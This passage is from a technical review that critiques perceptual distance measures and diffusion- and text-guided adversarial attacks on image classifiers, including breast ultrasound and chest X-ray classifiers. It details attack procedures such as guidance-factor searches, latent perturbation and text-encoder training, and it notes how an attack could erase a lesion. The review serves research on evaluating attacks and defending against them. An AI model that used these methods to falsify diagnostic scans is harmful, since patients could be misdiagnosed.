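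The network distance fitted the data less well than SSIM or the best pixel norms. On the macaw photograph, its median was 1.8 when participants first noticed a change to 288 scattered red values, but 13.6 when they first noticed PGD noise.

Sen and colleagues computed this network distance from only the last hidden layer of InceptionV3, rather than using LPIPS. That layer is close to the network's final decision and contains little information about where in the image a pattern lies. Their PGD noise was also designed to fool InceptionV3, so it had to change that layer's features to change the network's answer. The distance was therefore bound to be large for the amount of noise people saw. AlexNet's earlier layers are probably less affected by this problem.

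The two studies also tested distance measures differently. Sen and colleagues compared only changes at the threshold of visibility. Laidlaw and colleagues included both changes that few people noticed and changes that most people noticed, and this wider range makes a high correlation easier to reach. Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks also produced no isolated squares or dots like those in the earlier study, and their participants could not go back to the original image.

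The results are compatible because LPIPS may rank strong and weak versions of common attacks well and still misjudge a small, barely visible local change. Neither study tested LPIPS on such changes, which are the closest to what an attacker would make to hide one lesion.

SSIM also correlated well with the ratings that Fezza and colleagues collected over a wide range of attack strengths, with a linear correlation of 0.936 compared with 0.914 for L2. But peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a rescaled version of L2, reached 0.962, so SSIM's small lead disappears once L2 is rescaled.

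### Checks against radiologists

LPIPS was validated on photographs, using networks that were also trained on photographs. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on evaluating generated radiology images, says that LPIPS inherits the bias of that training. A network that learned to tell dog breeds apart may have no feature for the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. The good result with untrained weights is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that some of the benefit comes from the network's structure rather than its training.

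LPIPS also leaves the display problem unsolved. Its value for a CT scan depends on which window the researcher chooses, and doesn't change when a radiologist zooms in or moves closer to the screen.

Recent studies have mostly tested SSIM and PSNR, with poor results. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) made 1,571 altered versions of 323 chest X-rays by changing settings such as contrast and sharpness. Radiologists and radiographers rated how usable each image was for diagnosis, and SSIM and PSNR often disagreed with their ratings. *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Low-Dose CT Image Denoising Algorithms* (2024) also describes the two measures as usually disagreeing with human readers. It cites studies in which visual information fidelity, which measures how much information an image conveys to the visual system, did better on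 CT and MRI. *M3-Score* cites cases in which SSIM and PSNR missed local structural errors, and a finding that both underestimate blurring.

These results concern image quality rather than whether a change is visible. A radiologist may notice raised contrast at once and still find the X-ray perfectly usable. A low SSIM score could then correctly reflect the change despite a high quality rating. However, the evidence does undermine any claim that a high SSIM score means the diagnostic content has survived.

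LPIPS has had less testing of this kind. *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation in the Presence of Motion Artifacts* (2024) includes it among ten measures, but motion artefacts look quite different from adversarial noise. None of these comparisons tested whether radiologists can see an adversarial change.

### Medical features in place of photograph features

Woodland and colleagues found that Fréchet distances worked less well when the photograph network was replaced with one trained on medical images. They trained 16 image generators, four on each of four medical datasets, and had five specialists judge whether images were real. They then ranked the generators using 11 networks, seven trained on photographs and four on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images.

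The networks trained on photographs mostly agreed with each other and with the experts. The RadImageNet networks gave unstable rankings, and on liver CT they ranked people's top-rated generator among the worst. RadImageNet contains about 300,000 CT scans, so unfamiliarity with CT can't easily explain that failure.

The evidence for photograph features is weaker than this suggests. Woodland and colleagues call the correlation with expert judgement significant, but its p-value is 0.064, above their own limit of 0.05. On chest X-rays, the networks trained on photographs ranked the four generators in the same order as three radiologists. But in the real-or-fake test, the specialists accepted as real 48% of the fakes from the generator ranked third and 32% from the one ranked second. Which features seem better therefore depends partly on how the experts are asked.

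*Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) proposes a distance based on radiomics, hand-designed measurements of properties such as texture. When six programs converted MRI scans of the lower spine into CT-like images, FID ranked one program best even though its images had clearly lost bone structure. The radiomic distance and a version of FID with RadImageNet features both avoided this mistake. This is evidence for using medical features, at least when the aim is to preserve anatomy.

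The same paper compared the measures with three clinicians' ratings of 90 synthetic mammograms. The radiomic distance had a correlation of about −0.65 with perceived realism, so sets of images with smaller distances tended to look more realistic, while FID showed the opposite pattern. But there were only six data points, one for each combination of dataset and view, so the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.96 to +0.34. The test was also not independent, because the radiomic distance was the paper's own measure.

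### FID from a few hundred scans

FID needs many images because it estimates a covariance matrix for 2,048 features, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries. The features of n images vary around their average in at most n − 1 independent directions, so a matrix estimated from 300 scans has a rank of at most 299. The estimated variance is therefore zero in at least 1,749 directions, whatever the true variance is. Full rank requires at least 2,049 images, and even then the estimate would be noisy.

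The missing directions tend to make FID too high. Two samples of 300 scans from the same hospital would ideally have an FID of zero, but by chance they will vary in somewhat different directions. If they shared no direction at all, Σ₁Σ₂ would be zero and nothing would offset Σ₁ + Σ₂, so the formula would count all the variation in both samples as a difference between them. Real samples overlap a good deal, so the error is smaller, but it still depends on the sample size. An FID of 40 from 300 scans and an FID of 30 from 3,000 may therefore describe equally good images.

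Woodland and colleagues partly guard against this by dividing each distance by the distance between two random halves of the real images. The correction is imperfect because each half contains fewer images than the full set, which may inflate the distance between them. Their best liver CT generator scored 0.78 with InceptionV3, which, taken literally, would mean that its images were closer to the real ones than the two halves of the real set were to each other.

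Sample size also complicates the mammogram result in *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*. Each FID apparently compared 15 synthetic images with 90 real ones, so the covariance matrices had ranks of at most 14 and 89. FID could have failed on sets that small even with ideal features.

### Attacks optimised on the measure that scores them

If an attack keeps LPIPS below 0.1, a reported LPIPS of 0.09 shows only that the attack stayed within its limit, not that the change is invisible. Searching for images that fool the classifier at a low LPIPS also favours images for which LPIPS underestimates the visible change, because these allow a larger alteration for the same distance. A measure that works well on ordinary distortions can therefore fail on the images an attack selects.

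Choosing the version with the lowest LPIPS score has the same effect, even without optimisation. Suppose an attacker makes 20 altered versions of a scan whose changes are equally visible to people, and their LPIPS scores differ only by normally distributed random error. The lowest score will on average be 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, so reporting it makes the attack look subtler than it is.

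Evaluating an attack with a measure related to the one it minimised helps only partly. PSNR, for example, is not an independent check on an attack that minimised L2. LPIPS with a different network is a better check, but two networks trained on the same photographs may miss the same differences. Woodland and colleagues raise a similar concern about researchers who train a private feature network on their own data and use it to score their own generator.

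Perceptual distance measures can also overstate how visible a change is. Sen and colleagues measured noise with the network it was designed to fool, which overstated how large the noise looked to people. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish self-bounded attacks, in which the target network also computes LPIPS, from externally bounded ones, in which a separate network does. They use AlexNet as the external network in their main tests so that the same limit applies to every classifier. They also included images from their own LPIPS attacks in the human study, which is the right way to check for circularity. Medical studies would need to run the same check with clinicians.

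### A fixed budget in a different unit

LPIPS is a better unit than a pixel norm for comparing noise with warping or recolouring, but a fixed LPIPS bound, like a fixed norm bound, will be too loose for some images and too strict for others. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the true threshold of visibility may depend on the image, yet they apply the same ε to every photograph in a test.

LPIPS also lacks some of the precision that makes norms useful. A program can project an image back into an L∞ budget exactly, but it can only approximate this step for LPIPS. Changing the approximation lowered one classifier's accuracy against PPGD from 45.2% to 28.7% under the same AlexNet bound.

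LPIPS also doesn't account for the diagnosis. Because it averages over locations, removing a small nodule may add less to the distance than a harmless change in contrast across the whole X-ray, as can happen with L2. Before using ε = 0.5 as a limit on visible change in chest X-rays, a developer would have to measure how often radiologists notice changes of that size on their own screens. Radiologists would still need to check whether the diagnosis is the same.

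## Attacks made through diffusion models and text instructions

A diffusion model can alter a scan by regenerating it as a slightly different picture, whereas LPIPS and similar measures only score changes that another program has made.

### How a latent diffusion model works

A latent diffusion model works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. *Instruct2Attack* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses one whose encoder turns a 256-by-256 colour photograph into a 32-by-32 grid with four numbers at each position. This reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096. A decoder turns the latent back into an image.

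To train the model, a program adds a little noise to the latent in each of many steps and shrinks the latent slightly each time, so that the overall spread of values stays about the same:

z_t = √(1 − β_t) z_{t−1} + √β_t n_t.

Here β_t is a small number chosen in advance and n_t is fresh random noise. After two steps, the original latent z₀ has been multiplied by √((1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)), and the noise has a variance of (1 − β₂)β₁ + β₂, which equals 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂). The pattern continues, so if a_t is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t, the program can jump straight to any noise level:

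z_t = √a_t z₀ + √(1 − a_t) w, where w is random noise.

When a_t is 0.99, the latent keeps 99.5% of its original strength and the noise has a strength of 10%. When a_t is 0.01, these figures are reversed.

A network learns to predict w from the noisy latent, the step number and a text description. Its training loss is the squared difference between the real noise and its prediction ŵ. Solving the formula for z₀ then gives an estimate of the clean latent:

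ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − a_t) ŵ) / √a_t.

At high noise levels this estimate is poor, because dividing by √0.01 makes any error in ŵ almost ten times as large. A generator therefore removes the noise gradually. DDIM, a widely used method, combines the estimate with the predicted noise at the next lower level,

z_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} ẑ₀ + √(1 − a_{t−1}) ŵ,

and repeats this until no noise is left. The decoder then produces the image.

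The text enters through an encoder that turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which the network uses in its intermediate layers. To make the image follow the prompt more closely, the program predicts the noise with and without the text and exaggerates the difference:

ŵ = ŵ(no text) + s · [ŵ(text) − ŵ(no text)].

Setting s to 1 gives the ordinary prediction with text, and larger values push the image further towards the prompt.

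An attacker who wants to alter an existing scan has to make this process depend on that scan. One way is to add only some noise to the scan and have the model remove it. Another is inversion, which searches for the noise that the model would turn into that scan. A third is to use a model that takes the scan as a second input.

### Why the results look natural, and what can still go wrong

Each denoising step moves the latent towards the kind of image the model was trained on. Adversarial pixel noise is not typical of those images, so denoising tends to remove it. DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then denoises it with a diffusion model, relies on this. In tests by Liu and colleagues, PGD noise within 4/255 reduced an undefended ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs from 76.5% to zero. When DiffPure processed the attacked images first, accuracy was 69.2%, though the attack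 was not designed to get past the defence. An attack made through a diffusion model has to change features that denoising preserves, such as shapes and textures.

An adversarial image can look natural and still be very different from the original. *SCA* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares its own attack with nine others, including an earlier diffusion attack called ACA. ACA's images scored higher than the original photographs on five automatic measures that score an image by itself. But of the ten attacks, ACA produced the images least similar to the originals, as measured by LPIPS and SSIM. In one of ACA's images, a woman sitting in a sled had disappeared.

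An image's original label can become wrong in the same way, because a model that only pulls images towards ordinary chest X-rays does nothing to preserve a nodule.

Attacks of this kind differ in where the adversarial signal, the push towards a wrong answer, enters the process. It can enter through:

- gradient steps combined with the denoising;
- changes to the latent from which the model generates the image;
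- the strength with which the original image and the text guide each step;
- the words of the prompt.

### Gradient steps and changes to the latent

Diff-PGD works much like ordinary PGD, but before computing the classifier's loss it adds some noise to the current image and then denoises the result with a diffusion model. The gradient then favours changes that survive denoising. AdvDiffuser takes small gradient steps between the denoising steps.

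Attacking a classifier through a diffusion model is difficult because the classifier needs a clear picture, which doesn't exist until denoising ends. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that use a gradient from the final image in place of the gradient at an earlier, noisier step. The best direction can shift during denoising, so a change to the image that helps early on may be useless later. Calculating the exact gradient through every step takes a lot of computing power, and the search may exploit weaknesses in the diffusion model instead of the classifier, producing an image that no longer matches its prompt.

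Other attacks, such as DiffAttack, change the latent. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, tried two versions on a classifier that recognised 307 people's faces. One of them, semantic transformation, turns a photograph into noise and then adjusts the noise, the diffusion model's weights or both to minimise

LPIPS(x, x') − KL(f(x), f(x')).

The KL term measures how far the classifier's probabilities have moved. The program runs until the classifier's prediction changes to a different person. LPIPS is only a penalty here, with no upper limit, so the attack can change the picture as much as it needs to, which makes a 100% success rate less impressive. With access to the classifier's gradients, adjusting the noise succeeded on all 500 photographs, with an FID of 37.9, compared with 30.7 for the unaltered photographs. When the attack had to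 use another network's gradients, success fell to 59% and FID rose to 115. Adjusting the diffusion model's weights brought success back to 100%, but FID was still 97.

The other version, latent masking, replaces the regions of one person's latent that most affect the classifier's output with the same regions of another person's. It succeeded about 99% of the time. But a face with someone else's most recognisable features may no longer show the original person, in which case the classifier may not be wrong. The medical equivalent would be copying the most diagnostic part of another patient's X-ray into the X-ray being attacked.

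SCA is designed to stay closer to the original image. Some diffusion samplers add noise at each step, so that z_{t−1} = μ_t + σ_t n_t, where μ_t is the network's prediction, n_t is the noise and σ_t is its scale. SCA first makes noisy copies of the original at every level, then computes the n_t that leads from each copy to the next. Replaying these values reproduces the original latent. The attack keeps them fixed and changes only the starting noise, moving each number in it by at most 0.1. This is again an L∞ budget, now on the latent, and Pan and colleagues themselves warn that even small changes to a latent can alter the image greatly.

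Pan and colleagues' other safeguard is a detailed caption written by an image-captioning model. In their example, a long caption listing the cup, saucer, spoon and tablecloth kept the scene mostly intact, while a one-line caption let it change more. Without a caption, the image hardly changed and the attack failed. One photograph is little evidence, but it illustrates that text can help preserve an image as well as alter it. They leave the caption's encoding fixed to help preserve the image. Prompt2Perturb, an attack on ultrasound classifiers, and its chest X-ray successor instead optimise the text encoding.

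SCA's images had an average LPIPS distance of 0.14 from the originals, compared with 0.60 for ACA's, and each took about 10 seconds to make instead of 125. SCA's reported advantage in fooling other classifiers comes mostly from an error in the averages. For images made on one small network, Pan and colleagues give average success rates of 60.9% for SCA and 56.9% for ACA. Only the SCA average includes the network used to make the images, on which its success rate was 91.4%. Without that network, SCA's average is 57.5%.

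### Instruct2Attack

Instruct2Attack builds on InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a photograph according to a written instruction such as "make it in snow". The model is conditioned on both the original photograph and the instruction. An image encoder turns the photograph into a latent, which the network receives alongside the noisy latent at every step, and a text encoder processes the instruction.

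At each step the network predicts the noise three times: with neither condition (w₀), with the image only (w_I), and with both the image and the instruction (w_IL). An ordinary edit combines the predictions as

ŵ = w₀ + 1.5 (w_I − w₀) + 7.5 (w_IL − w_I).

The second term pulls the result towards the original photograph and the third towards the instruction. The attack multiplies each of these terms by a guidance factor:

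ŵ = w₀ + 1.5 α (w_I − w₀) + 7.5 β (w_IL − w_I).

α and β are grids with a separate value between 0 and 1 for each of the 4,096 numbers in the latent. Suppose the three predictions for one number are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.34. The ordinary edit gives 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.70, where α scales the second term and β scales the third. If the attack halves α for that number, the result is 0.55. If it instead sets β to zero, the result is 0.40, and the instruction has no direct effect there. The factors can weaken either kind of guidance but cannot reverse it or make it stronger than in the ordinary edit.

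The search for the factors works as follows:

1. Start with every factor at 1, which gives the ordinary edit.
2. Generate the image in 20 denoising steps.
3. Compute the classifier's loss, minus a penalty of 100 · max(0, d − 0.3), where d is the LPIPS distance from the original photograph.
4. Move each factor by 0.1 in the direction that raises this total, keeping it between 0 and 1.
5. Stop once the classifier is wrong and d is at most 0.3, or after 200 rounds.

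If the final image is still too far from the original, the program removes the text guidance and strengthens the image guidance until the image is within the limit. It then restores as much text guidance as the limit allows.

Liu and colleagues wrote four instructions to use on every photograph, one each for snow, night, a sketch and a vintage photo. GPT-4 wrote a fifth for each photograph, working from a captioning model's description, the object's category and 50 handwritten examples instead of the photograph itself. It was told not to change the category. For a panda, it suggested adding bamboo in the background.

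That order does not always protect the label. For a baby's crib, GPT-4 suggested adding a teddy bear, but "teddy bear" is one of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, the source of the photographs. A classifier that answered "teddy bear" would be naming something in the picture. Liu and colleagues relied on the instructions and the LPIPS limit to preserve the category, and did not have people label the edited photographs.

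### What the fall to 4.98% means

The best-known result is for Swin-L, a large image classifier that other researchers had trained on adversarial noise and that led a public ranking of robust ImageNet classifiers at the time. Liu and colleagues report that the attack reduced its accuracy from 59.56% to 4.98%, but 59.56% was not its accuracy on unaltered photographs.

| Attack | Swin-L without a defence | Swin-L trained on adversarial noise |
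|---|---|---|
| None | 85.06% | 78.92% |
| AutoAttack (pixel noise within 4/255) | 0.00% | 59.56% |
| StAdv (slight warping) | 2.96% | 51.62% |
| LPA (noise within an LPIPS of 0.3) | 0.00% | 1.40% |
| Instruct2Attack (LPIPS of 0.3) | 8.40% | 4.98% |

The 59.56% is the accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong noise attacks. The comparison therefore shows that resistance to pixel noise within a small L∞ budget gave hardly any protection against another kind of change. LPA, the LPIPS-bounded noise attack by Laidlaw and colleagues, reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 1.40% without using any text, so the comparison does not show that written instructions make an attack unusually strong.

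Instruct2Attack has a clear advantage over noise when a diffusion model cleans the images first. In a test on 200 photographs, the attacks were adapted to get past DiffPure, a defense that does this cleaning. The accuracy of Swin-B, a smaller relative of Swin-L, fell from 80% to 68.5% under PGD, 62.5% under LPA and 20.5% under Instruct2Attack. We would expect this if the edits look more like natural images than the noise does.

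A second experiment, on 500 photographs and undefended classifiers, separates the edit from the attack.

| Version of the photograph | ResNet-18 accuracy | Swin-L accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 82.4% |
| Ordinary snow edit | 64.0% | 82.4% |
| Text factors adjusted | 24.8% | 54.2% |
| Image factors adjusted | 19.0% | 36.0% |
| Both adjusted | 2.0% | 8.8% |

Adding snow did not change Swin-L's accuracy and changed ResNet-18's only slightly. Almost all of the drop in accuracy came from the search over guidance factors, and weakening the link to the original photograph lowered accuracy more than weakening the instruction did. The wording of the instruction also had little effect, with the adversarially trained Swin-L's accuracy ranging from 3.6% with the sketch instruction to 6.8% with GPT-4's instructions.

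These results are hard to reconcile with one of Liu and colleagues' explanations, that the failures occur because scenes such as snow and night are rare in training data. If rarity were the main cause, the ordinary snow edit should have done more harm. The instruction seems to determine what the altered picture looks like, but to have much less effect on whether the classifier gets it wrong.

The LPIPS limit of 0.3 also does little to keep the change subtle, since the ordinary edits, which are openly visible, had an average distance of 0.29 from the originals. With a limit of 0.1, the attack still reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 15.6%.

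Some of the success rates count errors that the attack did not cause. Liu and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 misclassified 82.58% of the images made to fool Swin-L. This was apparently the version trained on adversarial noise, which misclassifies 47.08% of photographs even when they are unaltered.

### Attacks written in ordinary words

Instruct2Attack (2023) needs gradients from both the classifier and the image generator. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses no gradients from either. Instead of altering an original photograph, it searches for prompts that lead Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to make pictures the classifier gets wrong. The prompts fill in a template with a number, a colour, an animal, its appearance and gesture, a background, the weather and a viewing angle. The animal stays fixed, and its name serves as the correct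 label.

The search imitates evolution. It starts with 20 random prompts for each animal and scores each prompt by

share of its images misclassified + 0.1 × match with the animal's name.

CLIP, a network that compares images with text, supplies the second part. The program is more likely to combine prompts with higher scores, and it occasionally changes a word at random. In each generation, it also removes two of the lowest-scoring prompt's words from the vocabulary, which reduced the number of queries in one test from 201 to 127. The attacker needs only the classifier's final answers.

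After at most eight generations, the classifier got 84.7% of the images wrong, compared with 36.5% for random words and 4.1% for prompts that named only the animal. Because the prompts are readable, Zhu and colleagues could also count which words were most common in the most successful ones. "Green" appeared in 61% of them, "stretching" in 53% and "foggy" in 46%.

Zhu and colleagues then searched Google for photographs matching some of these descriptions, such as a stretching cat or a horse in fog. The classifier got 21 of 50 wrong, compared with 7 of 50 photographs found with random words. The samples are small, but this is good evidence that some of the weaknesses also affect real photographs. Others may matter less in practice, because few classifiers will have to recognise subjects as unusual as a green horse.

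The search also shows how easily an attack can produce images that no longer fit the correct label. Ten volunteers rated how clearly the animal was present in the images, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 8.1 with the CLIP term and 3.3 without it. When the program was rewarded only for misclassification, it apparently often found pictures in which the animal was hard to recognise. The difference is surprisingly large given how little weight the CLIP term has. Each prompt produced eight images in the main experiment, so one more misclassified image would add 0.125 to the score, while going from no CLIP match to a perfect one would add only 0.1.

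### A preview and a matching control image

Hu and colleagues also generate images from text, but they use gradients. Before each change to the noisy latent, their program makes a rough preview of the final image in up to four large denoising steps and computes the classifier's gradient on that preview instead of on the half-finished image. In one test, images made to fool one classifier succeeded on average 60.1% of the time across six classifiers, compared with 43.3% without the preview.

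The rules for success are stricter than usual. If the prompt describes a great white shark and the classifier answers "tiger shark", the attack does not count as a success, because the classifier still recognised a shark. On one set of images, the average success rate was 62.0% with ImageNet's original categories and 47.9% in a separate test with the broader ones. The prompts also differed, so the stricter rule may not explain the whole gap.

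The other rule requires a control for each adversarial image, which is a similar image generated from the same prompt without attacking the classifier. An attack counts as a success only if the classifier labels the control correctly. This guards against a generator that draws sharks poorly, because the classifier would then fail on the control too. In the main tests, the average LPIPS distance between the two images was only about 0.03 to 0.05, so an object filling most of the frame is unlikely to have turned into something else. The rule would be much less reassuring for a small lung nodule, which an attack can remove with little effect on LPIPS.

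The attack was weaker against general-purpose models that answer questions about images. It fooled LLaVA-1.5 in 22% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 35%. Random guessing among the four possible answers would be wrong 75% of the time. Judging from these percentages, the test seems to have used only about 40 images, and both models are small by current standards.

### Why colour and weather do not carry over to scans

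Attacks on photographs can change the weather, the lighting and sometimes an object's colour without changing the correct answer, since a dog in fog is still a dog. In medical images, clinicians often use these kinds of properties to make the diagnosis. On a chest X-ray, where air looks dark and fluid looks pale, the nearest equivalent of fog is a haze over the lungs, which can be a sign of fluid or infection. On breast ultrasound, the darkness, texture and edge of a mass help a radiologist judge whether it might be cancer. Uneven colour in a mole is one of the warning signs of melanoma.

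Some changes to a scan should not affect the diagnosis, such as a slightly different patient position, a moved side marker or a somewhat higher exposure. But an attacker can request far more than these in a prompt, and a generator may not keep to harmless changes. Asked for a brighter X-ray, it could brighten the whole picture evenly or add a pale patch to one lung. CoRPA, an attack on chest X-ray classifiers, deliberately works with clinical findings.

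Compression adds a risk unrelated to the prompt. If a chest X-ray 40 cm wide passes through an encoder with 32 positions across, each position covers about 12.5 mm, which is wider than many nodules. The decoder also uses neighbouring positions, so a nodule will not necessarily disappear, but it may blur or change shape. A larger input image would reduce this problem. A model trained mostly on common diseases could also replace a rare abnormality with more typical tissue.

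The search for an adversarial image may itself tend to remove the disease. An attack on a dog classifier would have to change most of the picture to turn a dog into a teapot, but an X-ray with a small nodule is almost identical to the same X-ray without it, and both look natural. If the classifier is good at finding nodules, the easiest way to make a natural image that it will call healthy may be to erase the nodule, which would make the classifier's answer correct.

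A control like the one Hu and colleagues use would help separate these possibilities. Researchers could show radiologists, in random order, the original scan, a version passed only through the encoder and decoder, a version regenerated without any adversarial signal, and the attacked version. If the radiologists no longer see the nodule in the second or third version, the generator removed it without any adversarial signal.

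## Text-guided attacks on ultrasound and chest X-rays

Two studies have attacked medical classifiers by training the text input of a diffusion model. *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)* (Medghalchi, Heidari and colleagues, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025) altered breast ultrasound images. Pal and colleagues used a similar method on chest X-rays in August 2026. In both attacks, a program adjusts the numbers that encode the text until the classifier misclassifies the regenerated scan. The scan stays almost unchanged because the text does not request a visible edit such as snow or fog.

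Both studies present the method as a way to address the weaknesses of norm budgets. *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)* states in its conference abstract that a fixed norm budget "does not align with human perception". Pal and colleagues add that a small pixel distance does not make a change clinically plausible.

### Training a text encoder against a classifier

Prompt2Perturb starts from a plain description of the scan's class, such as "ultrasound image of benign tumor in breast". The description steers Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public latent diffusion model trained on pictures from the web. The generator and the classifier stay frozen, and only the text encoder changes. For each scan, the program repeats the following steps 500 times:

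1. Encode the scan into a latent z₀, and encode the prompt with the current text encoder.
2. Pick one of the first 50 noise steps at random and add that much noise w to the latent.
3. Have the generator predict the noise, estimate the clean latent in a single jump, and decode it into an image.
4. Run the classifier on the image and compute the loss.
5. Adjust the text encoder's weights to lower the loss.
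6. Keep the image if its mean squared pixel difference from the original is the smallest so far.

If L is the classifier's cross-entropy loss and ŵ is the predicted noise, the attack minimises

−10¹⁰ · L + mean of (w − ŵ)².

The first term falls as the classifier becomes more wrong. Medghalchi and colleagues added the second to keep the altered scan similar to the original, but it can have very little influence next to a weight of ten billion. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic carries about seven significant digits, so rounding would probably erase most of the term's contribution. When they removed it, the success rate on one dataset fell from 0.97 to 0.96 and the similarity scores hardly changed. They defend the term with an example image that has fewer streaks and looks smoother, but smoothness is a doubtful advantage in ultrasound, where real tissue is full of speckle.

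The last step, which does more to keep the scan close to the original, relies on a norm. Mean squared error is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of pixel values, so it ranks candidate images exactly as L2 does. This is compatible with the case against *fixed* budgets, because each scan gets the smallest change the program finds, much as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. But the choice between candidates still depends on a measure by which a missing lesion can count as a smaller change than a faint, harmless haze.

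The printed algorithm also doesn't check that the classifier is wrong before keeping an image. Followed literally, it would favour images from early rounds, when the text encoder had barely changed and the images had hardly any noise. The reported success rates are far too high for that, so the actual program presumably does check. Pal and colleagues explicitly describe this check in their binary attack, which picks the closest image among those that succeeded.

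### Results on breast ultrasound

Medghalchi and colleagues used three public datasets. BUSI has 780 images from 600 women, with 437 images showing benign tumours, 210 malignant tumours and 133 normal tissue. BUS-BRA has 1,875 images from 1,064 patients, and UDIAT has 163 images from 163 patients. These two datasets contain only benign and malignant cases. On each dataset they trained three standard networks, DenseNet121, ResNet34 and SqueezeNet1.1, and attacked the validation images that each network had classified correctly. The success rate is the share of those images that the network misclassified after the attack, and the similarity scores cover only successful attacks.

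These are the results for DenseNet121 on BUSI:

| Attack | Success rate | FID | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt2Perturb | 0.98 | 45.84 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Diff-PGD | 1.00 | 111.03 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| FGSM | 0.88 | 123.51 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| PGD | 0.57 | 378.62 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Prompt2Perturb had a lower LPIPS and a lower FID than Diff-PGD, the other diffusion attack, in all nine combinations of dataset and network. Its success rate ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. However, Diff-PGD succeeded more often in eight of the nine combinations and had the higher SSIM in seven. The paper therefore overstates its results when it describes Prompt2Perturb as more effective than existing attacks and claims greater structural similarity.

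The success rates don't separate missed cancers from false alarms. About two thirds of the images in BUS-BRA and UDIAT show benign tumours, and a successful attack on one of these makes the classifier label it malignant. If the attack worked equally well on both classes, most of its successes on these two datasets were false alarms.

Medghalchi and colleagues also varied the method on BUSI with ResNet34:

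| Version | Success rate | LPIPS | SSIM | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 steps | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 43.03 | 178 |
| No noise-prediction term | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 43.58 | 178 |
| First 20 steps | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 49.97 | 98 |
| First 100 steps | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 38.06 | 280 |

They settled on 50 steps as a compromise between quality and time. The times are odd, though, because the printed algorithm runs the generator once per round, whichever step it draws, so a higher limit should not make the attack slower. The code that produced these results probably differs from the printed algorithm in a way that affects running time.

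### What the text can do at step 50

Stable Diffusion's full noise schedule has 1,000 steps. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, give the noise added at step t as

β_t = (√0.00085 · (1 − i) + √0.012 · i)², with i = (t − 1)/999.

Multiplying the factors (1 − β) over the first 50 steps gives a₅₀ ≈ 0.953. Noise therefore makes up at most about 4.7% of the variance in Prompt2Perturb, and the original latent keeps at least about 97.6% of its amplitude.

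The formula for the estimated clean latent can be rearranged to show how far the attack can move the scan:

ẑ₀ − z₀ = √((1 − a_t)/a_t) · (w − ŵ).

If the generator predicts the noise perfectly, the latent comes back unchanged. Otherwise the error is multiplied by a factor that depends only on the step.

| Step | Share of variance that is noise | Change in the latent for a noise error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
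| 20 | 1.8% | 0.13 |
| 50 | 4.7% | 0.22 |
| 100 | 10.5% | 0.34 |
| 500 | 72% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 14.6 |

The values in a Stable Diffusion latent typically vary by about 1. At step 50, even a generator that removed none of the noise would move the latent by only about 0.2. The output stays near the original whatever the prompt, because there is so little noise to remove.

The step limit therefore works much like ε. In the results, success fell to 0.83 with a limit of 20 and didn't rise when the limit went from 50 to 100. The limit is softer than ε, though, because a badly distorted text encoding can still produce a very large noise error. The noise-prediction term also penalises a norm, the L2 distance between the two latents, because by the formula above (w − ŵ)² is the squared change in the latent multiplied by a_t/(1 − a_t).

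The prompt also has very little influence on the generator at these steps. In *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting*, Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues (2023) took a picture that Stable Diffusion made from a prompt about a cabin on a snowy mountain. They measured how well the model predicted the noise given either that prompt or an unrelated one, "Two dogs playing". The two prompts gave nearly the same loss up to about step 400, and the right prompt helped only at noisier steps. The researchers therefore searched from step 500 upwards to recover readable prompts from pictures.

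Medghalchi and colleagues cite this finding as their inspiration for using only a few steps, but they chose the end of the schedule where the choice of prompt matters least. The first version of their paper (2024) described this range as the one where the generator forms coarse shapes, while the conference version correctly associates the same 50 steps with edges and fine texture. The conference version also compares the resulting changes to those from a different ultrasound frequency or probe angle, but it does not test that comparison against real scans taken with different settings.

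The attack leaves the words of the prompt unchanged but alters the numbers the encoder turns them into, so nobody could read the trained encoding as an instruction. Mahajan and colleagues explain that encodings learned without restriction usually lie far from those of any real word, and their method forces each one back to the nearest entry in the vocabulary. Prompt2Perturb has no such step. Medghalchi and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion's vocabulary lacks the word "benign", and they present the training as a way around this. But the training rewards wrong classifications, and nothing in it rewards a better representation of what "benign" means.

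So these attacks are text-guided only in that they adjust numbers in the part of the model that normally handles text. Zhu and colleagues could list the words that made their prompts work on animal pictures, but no such list exists for these attacks. Neither study reports rerunning the attack from "Two dogs playing", or from random numbers in place of a sentence, to measure how much the medical wording contributes. If the attack succeeded just as often and its images stayed just as close to the originals, the wording would not matter.

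### The chest X-ray attack

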